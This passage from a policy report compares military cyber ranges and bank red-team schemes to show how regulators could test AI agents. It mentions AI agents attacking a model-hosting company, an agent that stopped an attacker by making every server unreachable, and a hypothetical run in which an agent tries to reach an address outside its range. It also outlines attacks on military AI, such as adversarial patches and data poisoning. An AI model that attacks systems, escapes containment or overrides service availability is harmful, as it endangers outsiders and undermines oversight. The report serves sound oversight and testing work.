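DOT&E itself has also shrunk. In May 2025 it was overseeing the testing of 173 weapons programmes. It removed 90 of them (52%) from oversight after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts, according to a government audit described in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of those programmes had ended or merged with others, so the number overstates the loss of oversight. In other cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer needed. The auditors also found gaps in the office's expertise. DOT&E plans to study how recent cuts to the Pentagon's testing workforce have affected expertise in important fields.

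### Shared ranges in Europe and a mock town in Alabama

The US complex belongs to one government, while Estonia's military range also serves Estonia's allies. The defence ministry set up a foundation, CR14, to run the range. NATO uses the range for its own cyber exercises, and it also hosts Locked Shields, a large international exercise. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn, has organised Locked Shields in most years since 2010.

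In Locked Shields, teams from different countries defend identical copies of a fictional country's networks. A red team launches roughly the same set of attacks against every team, so the organisers can compare the teams' performance. In 2022, more than 2,000 people from 32 countries took part.

The organisers divide the work among colour-coded teams. A green team builds the networks and keeps them running, a yellow team reports on how the exercise is going, and a white team writes the scenario, sets the rules and controls the pace. The white team also gives the defenders non-technical problems, such as a legal question or a call from a journalist.

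Defenders score points both for stopping attacks and for keeping services available. A team that disconnected its power station's computers would lose points for the blackout. The same rule would have penalised the AI defenders in Dynamic Cyber Ranges, which stopped their attacker by making every server unreachable.

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on defence, has tried to connect existing ranges. Eleven countries launched its Cyber Ranges Federation project in 2017. If one country has a good model of a power grid and another has experienced red-teamers, an exercise could use both without either having to build a second range. But the partners have to agree on software, secrecy and who can stop an event, whereas the US complex can settle such questions under one office. Malware could also spread through any link between ranges, so each link needs its own outbound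 controls.

The FBI's Kinetic Cyber Range, at Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, is a physical imitation of ordinary places in a town, containing the kinds of connected devices that investigators find there. Trainees practise finding and preserving digital evidence, and can see how an attack on a computer affects the equipment it controls. They couldn't learn from a virtual network to notice a camera behind a shelf, or to avoid destroying evidence by unplugging the wrong box. But each room takes up space and someone has to reset it by hand, so a range like this is poorly suited to hundreds of repeated runs.

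### What have military red teams done with AI?

Most US military work on red-teaming AI has focused on attacks against models. The Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at West Point, developed a platform called PROTECT that runs simulated attacks on a machine learning model and its data, then reports the weaknesses it finds, much as Dioptra does. The institute also has a cyber range, CyberVAN, which combines simulated and emulated networks and can imitate anything from a small battlefield network to a large organisation's. Researchers use it to generate data, test tools and train people.

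According to AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, the institute applied this work by helping the developers of TITAN, an Army system for processing intelligence, red-team their data and AI. It then began advising Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to develop and deploy AI models. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer who led the institute's data science division, said in 2024 that the Army office that usually does red-teaming had never red-teamed AI. He expected the necessary tools and training to take another couple of years.

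The institute's public account describes its tools and plans in some detail but gives no success rates for attacks on TITAN or Linchpin, so it is weak evidence about how secure those systems are.

Bastian later became manager of SABER, DARPA's programme to build a red team for AI on the battlefield. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or tidy physical settings, and nobody had demonstrated them in real military operations, so their risk there was largely unknown. DARPA also reports Bastian's view that the military had no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in use.

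SABER's targets are ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. Its red team can attack more than the model. For example, to attack a self-driving supply truck, the team could confuse its image classifier with a patterned board beside the road, dazzle its camera, tamper with the data link to its base, or corrupt the classifier's training data. A testbed that contained only the classifier couldn't be used to test attacks on the camera or the link.

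DARPA planned about two years of work in four stages, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The team would plan for four months, spend nine months on exercises with ground vehicles, repeat the process with drones, and then write up the lessons and methods.

The first exercises were meant to establish baselines, which matter because battlefield vehicles also fail without being attacked. In a hypothetical example, the truck completes 45 of 50 trips when nobody attacks it and 30 of 50 when the red team does. Readers who saw only the second result might blame the attack for all 20 failures, although about five would probably have happened anyway. The testers would also need similar roads and weather for both sets of trips, because different conditions could explain some of the gap.

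DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that language models, the kind of AI that attacked Hugging Face, were outside the scope of SABER's exercises, which focus on models that classify things or control vehicles. Experience with language models could still help a bidder, because some methods carry over. The red team has to work on site, but DARPA expected that researchers could do much of the work between exercises without secrecy. Some of SABER's methods may therefore become public even if the results of its attacks don't. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results.

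DOT&E has also started to assess AI. In October 2024 its staff took part in a Navy event that set AI-assisted attackers against AI-assisted defenders, which is closer to AISI's work than SABER is. The public report doesn't describe how well either side performed. DOT&E has also held three working groups on how to evaluate such systems. Only one of the 72 assessments and campaigns that its cyber programme lists for fiscal 2025 has AI and machine learning as its stated subject, though others may have included AI.

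## What can civilian oversight bodies take from military ranges?

Financial regulators in Britain and the EU already oversee simulated attacks on working banks. Their schemes share several practices with military ranges, so they help show what a regulator, safety institute or auditor could borrow for testing AI. Most of the practices would transfer, but some need legal powers or steady funding that many civilian bodies lack.

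### How regulators test banks

Britain's scheme, CBEST, has been in use since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a bank can undergo a test because regulators choose it as part of routine supervision, because it asks for one, or because regulators want to check its repairs after an incident.

The bank appoints a control group, a few senior staff who manage the test and hide it from their colleagues, including the security team whose job is to detect the attack. The bank hires one company to work out who might attack it and how, and another to carry out the attack. The Bank of England accredits both companies. The regulator and the control group agree in writing on what the testers should try to steal, alter or disrupt. The testers need permission for every system in scope to avoid breaking the Computer Misuse Act.

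The testers attack the systems the bank uses every day, unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to. The assessment takes 9 to 12 months on average. A bank can't pass or fail, but it has to write a plan for fixing its weaknesses, and the regulator tracks the repairs.

The EU's equivalent, TIBER-EU, dates from 2018, according to the European Central Bank's guide for the largest banks (ECB, 2025). An EU law now requires banks selected by the authorities to undergo such a test at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow reports. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the authority appoints a test manager who is independent of the bank's control team and can invalidate the test if anyone cheats. The bank may continue the test to learn from it, but it gets no certificate, and authorities in other EU countries won't recognise the result.

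A comment in Professional Security describes CBEST tests as "limited point in time assessments", though it adds that 13 of them identified 469 successful attack tactics, or about 36 per test. The tests evidently find many weaknesses to fix, but they are less useful for judging whether a bank will still be secure a year later.

Both schemes test a defender. They would apply almost unchanged to a bank whose security desk uses an AI assistant, because the assistant is one more system to attack. They would need more changes if a regulator wanted to know what an AI agent can do as the attacker, because the agent would then do the work of the accredited testers.

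### Who runs the test, and who can stop it?

A developer that runs its own range can get a reassuring result by setting a tight token limit or by failing to notice that the attack route is broken. An operator separate from both the attacker and the developer would have less reason to do either, provided it doesn't depend on them for income.

CBEST doesn't go this far, because the bank chooses and pays the testers. Instead, the bank must report testers who manipulate the process, and the testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left weak systems out of scope, warned its security team or pressed them for a good result. The regulator can also ask for every draft report, which would show whether a finding disappeared before the final version.

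These rules help, but testers who want the bank's next contract still have a reason to stay quiet, like the auditors in Gujarat. An AI regulator could remove that reason by assigning the operator and paying it from a common fund.

**A white cell** is a neutral team with the power to stop a test. Such a team would have had less reason than OpenAI's own staff to let the run continue after the June alarm. But it would need a working stop switch, enough technical knowledge to understand an alert, and authority to act without first persuading the testers.

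In both banking schemes, the bank's own control group can halt the test at any time. That makes sense for a bank, which would suffer most of the damage from a crashed payment system. An escaped AI agent is more likely to harm outsiders, so the developer shouldn't be the only party able to stop a test. It is probably safest to let the white cell, the range operator and the developer each stop a run alone, but not restart it alone.

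People also need to practice making that decision. Dan Waddell, a partner in IBM's federal cybersecurity business, suggested a sequence of exercises in Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026). Executives work through AI scenarios, technical staff separately face AI-assisted attacks, and then the two groups do an exercise together. A regulator could use the joint exercise to find out whether an engineer's warning reaches the person with authority to stop a test, and how long that takes.

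### Testers, permission and clean-up

Certification keeps out testers who might damage a system or miss an obvious weakness. The military relies on the NSA and Cyber Command to certify its testers. In CBEST, individuals who have passed specified examinations must sign off every major step. A civilian body needs a credible examiner and enough testing work to make the qualification worth having. It could start with the certificates from CREST, the membership body for security-testing companies, which has also published guidance for financial supervisors setting up similar schemes.

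Those certificates would not be enough for AI tests. Someone who is good at breaking into banks' systems may not know how to contain an agent, or how many runs it takes to measure a success rate reliably. An AI qualification should cover both. Even a certified person can't vouch for how an agent will behave, so the regulator would also have to approve the harness and the model version.

Written authorisation for each event is the easiest practice to copy. It stops testers from stretching an old approval to cover a new target, provided the signer has authority to consent for every machine. TIBER-EU contracts also list forbidden acts, such as threatening employees or destroying equipment without authorisation. For an AI agent, technical controls have to enforce as much of that list as possible.

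A regulator that plans 60 runs of one agent can authorise them as a batch, with a rule that the approval lapses if the model, range or network access changes.

**Verified clean-up** would stop one test from contaminating the next or leaving a way into a real company. TIBER-EU calls for this even on live systems. Testers have to remove back doors and change or delete stolen passwords, and their tools should have "kill switches" tied to a date and the permitted targets. The framework also warns that a bank could reinstall the testers' malware if it later restores a backup made during the test.

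Clean-up depends on a complete record of what the attacker changed, and someone other than the attacker must check the result. When the attacker is an AI agent, that record has to come from the harness and the network.

A civilian range could also publish how it cleans up, which the US military range doesn't appear to have done. Suppose its staff hide 100 harmless marker files in disks, memory and backups, then run the wiping tool. If an outside checker then finds none, the result is compatible with a survival rate of up to 3.6% for files like these. An agent might hide files more cleverly, so the checker should also test hiding places the staff didn't suggest.

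### Sharing a range and paying for it

A range that serves one small regulator may sit idle for much of the year. Ohio shares one range among many users. The state's higher education department and the office that oversees its National Guard sponsor the Ohio Cyber Range Institute, which has main sites at the universities of Cincinnati and Akron. The University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Cyber Range Institute* describes a self-contained network with coordinated scheduling. The institute runs the range for the state and works through 19 regional centres, according to the University of Cincinnati's *State continues support for the Ohio Cyber Range* (2026).

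The University of Cincinnati's *UC hosts cybersecurity training exercise* (2022) quotes Ohio's adjutant general, who heads its National Guard, as saying schools, governments and businesses could all use the range for testing and training. That year the institute hosted a four-day exercise for the Ohio Cyber Reserve, a force of civilian volunteers under the adjutant general's command. A four-day exercise in summer 2026 brought together the National Guard, state agencies and private companies.

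Ohio shows that a university can run a range for users with very different needs. It is weaker evidence that such a range could hold a dangerous AI agent, because most of the institute's published work is training. A developer would also want proof that the hardware is reliably wiped before putting an unreleased model on machines that students had used the day before.

Booking a shared range would also be difficult. In April 2026 the institute hosted a hacking contest for 226 students in 68 teams. A safety institute with four days to test a model before release couldn't wait for a contest to finish, so the range would need spare capacity or a rule about which users can displace others.

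A range also needs continuing funding. The Pentagon funds its main range centrally, whereas Ohio has relied at least partly on separate grants. In 2024 the state provided $6.5 million to replace the range's original hardware and add about 20% more capacity, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Cyber Range Institute receives $6.5M in state funding* (2024). In 2026 it added $227,000. Grants like these can buy servers, but a range also needs engineers every year, and they are hard to hire when their salaries depend on a future grant.

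A standing budget lasts only if the legislature keeps renewing it. In the military, DOT&E must comment on whether the facilities and funding for operational tests are adequate. A similar duty could help a civilian body by making a shortfall public before its range became useless, though it wouldn't guarantee any money.

### What does not transfer

The Pentagon can order its own units to undergo an attack. A civilian body tests private companies, so it needs either a law or their goodwill. The EU has such a law for banks, but AISI relies on goodwill alone, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its access to models before release has been under threat. In November, the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the UK's framework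 for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to obtain a model or halt its deployment.

Military ranges normally operate in secret, but a civilian regulator should account to the public. Financial regulators compromise by publishing the lessons from recent CBEST tests each year without naming the banks (Bank of England, 2024). This works because there are many banks, but it would work badly for frontier models, which only a handful of companies build. If a report said that "one developer's" agents had attacked a company that hosts AI models, readers would know which developer it meant. An AI regulator should therefore name the developer and withhold only the technical details that would help an attacker.

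A soldier on a military red team who ignores an order to stop can be punished, and a CBEST testing company can lose its accreditation, but an AI agent faces neither penalty. Lazer and colleagues point out that most controls are designed for AI systems that are short-lived, narrow in scope or under human supervision.

A regulator shouldn't let an AI agent attack a bank's live systems the way human testers do, because penalties don't restrain an agent. The agent should attack a closed replica instead. This makes the test less realistic, since a replica won't contain every forgotten account and careless habit of a real bank. Accredited human testers could recover some of that realism by trying the agent's most worrying steps on the real systems, under the usual CBEST rules.

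The banking schemes are also too slow for AI. An EU bank has up to six months after notification to submit a detailed scope, according to National Law Review, and three years can pass between tests. About two months separated the OpenAI model that failed AISI's Zero Energy range from the one that solved it. An AI regulator needs its range, contracts and testers ready before a developer announces a model, and needs to schedule tests around releases rather than at fixed intervals.

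### Should a regulator own its range?

A civilian body can build its own range, book time on a shared national one or hire a contractor's.

| | Own range | Shared national range | Contracted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | High, if its funding is secure | Depends on who controls bookings and records | Low, if the contractor also works for developers |
| Cost | High fixed cost, low cost per extra test | Users split the fixed cost | Little to pay at first, but more per test |
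| Expertise | The body must recruit and keep specialists | One team serves many users | Available at once, but leaves with the contractor |
| Speed | Fast once built | Slow when other users have booked it | Fast if a suitable range already exists |

Whether an oversight body would spend less by owning a range or hiring a contractor depends mainly on how many tests it runs. In an invented example, owning a range costs £3 million a year plus £20,000 per test, and a contractor charges £150,000 per test. Ownership becomes cheaper at 24 tests a year. A body that runs five tests a year would need a strong reason other than cost to own a range.

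Independence can be such a reason. The firm Irregular tests models for the companies that build them, so a regulator that relied on it would have to trust it to report its other customers' mistakes. The regulator can reduce this risk by requiring the contractor to disclose its clients and by keeping its own copy of the logs.

In practice, the options overlap, since AISI built its own Zero Energy range with a contractor's help. The build took five months, so owning a range makes testing fast only after a long delay, and only while the range remains hard enough to be useful.

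Hiring experts may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than private companies. A national institute can probably attract such staff more easily than the regulator of a single industry, though, because it can offer them work on the newest models.

Hiring a contractor makes the most sense for an auditor that needs a range once or twice a year. Regulators of banking, energy and telecoms could reasonably share a range, since they would use much of the same equipment. A national safety institute that tests every frontier model has the best case for owning its range.

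### How much should civilian testers depend on defence agencies?

Defence and intelligence agencies have secure buildings, experienced attackers and secret information about foreign hackers. A civilian body could save years of work by using their ranges and staff, but there are four reasons to be wary.

First, their aims can conflict with a regulator's. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw secret and use it, while a regulator would want the manufacturer to fix it. Second, the public can't check a classified result, and a developer can't easily challenge one. Third, access can depend on national interests, as AISI found when the White House delayed its access to new models. Fourth, a civilian regulator would probably have to wait behind military users, who are already short of red teams.

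One argument for accepting intelligence agencies' help is that few other bodies can handle classified threats. Britain's NCSC, for example, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its early-warning service for companies draws on information unavailable elsewhere, and regulators check whether a bank has signed up for it before a CBEST test. The NCSC also helped AISI improve its containment after the July incident. A regulator that refused such help might prepare for outdated attacks or repeat a containment mistake that the agency could have spotted.

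This is a good argument for using defence agencies' knowledge, but a weaker one for letting them run the tests. Under TIBER-EU, a national intelligence agency may review a general report on who threatens the country's financial sector and how, but it has no role in judging the bank being tested. Private companies then plan and carry out each attack, and a civilian authority oversees it.

The arrangement works as long as a summary of the threat is enough to design a realistic test. When the details have to stay secret, the regulator needs a few staff with security clearance to judge whether the scenario makes sense. Many AI tests don't raise this problem because testers can set them up without classified information, for example by planting a badly stored password.

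The same division of work could apply to incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the NCSC and AISI are working on how to respond when AI agents cause harm, and that the government will look at how organisations could report near misses. A defence agency may be the best recipient for an urgent report, but a civilian body should publish the lesson, because other testers may otherwise leave the same connection open.

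### One test by a civilian regulator

Suppose an AI regulator can legally require access to models. It wants to know whether a new agent, with its misuse filters off, could break into a water company's network and change how much chlorine a treatment plant adds. It plans 30 runs on a closed replica of the network, with a simulated plant.

| Role | Who does it | What they decide | What they may not do |
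|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | The regulator | The question, the testers and what follows from the result | Change the success criteria after the first run |
| Range operator | A university with a shared range | How to build, isolate and wipe the network | Take money from the developer |
| Testers | An accredited company | How to set up the harness and run the agent | Restart a run that someone has stopped |
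| White cell | Three specialists from outside both teams | Whether to stop, and whether a run counts | Help the agent without recording it |
| Model supplier | The developer | How to load the model securely | See the network or the tasks in advance |
| Adviser on the target | The water company | Whether the replica is realistic | Connect any real equipment |
| Adviser on threats | A defence agency | Which attackers the scenario should resemble | Judge the result or block its publication |
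| Checker | An independent auditor | Whether the clean-up worked | Work for any of the others |

The regulator signs one authorisation for the 30 runs. It lists the model version, the range version, the dates and everyone who can stop the test. The testers first use a script to confirm that the attack is possible, and the white cell practises an emergency stop.

In run 12, the agent tries to contact an address outside the range. The network control blocks the attempt, and the white cell stops the run. The testers want to resume the same afternoon because nothing got out, but the authorisation requires a review by someone outside the test. The regulator asks the auditor to do it. The auditor finds that the operator had left an automatic update service switched on, which gave the agent an outside address to try. The operator removes the service, and the testers repeat the script and the emergency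 stop. The regulator then signs a new authorisation because the range has changed. The white cell rules that run 12 doesn't count, so the testers replace it.

The agent changes the chlorine setting in 18 of the 30 valid runs (60%), which is compatible with a true success rate between about 41% and 77%. The regulator tells the developer and the water company that day. The operator wipes the range, and the auditor searches it for leftover files before the next user arrives.

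Sixty days later, the regulator publishes the model's name, the success rate, the lack of human defenders in the replica, and an account of run 12. It withholds the attack steps until water companies have had time to fix the weaknesses. The defence agency can ask the regulator to remove a technical detail, but the regulator decides and records the request. The developer can add a response to the report but can't edit the findings.
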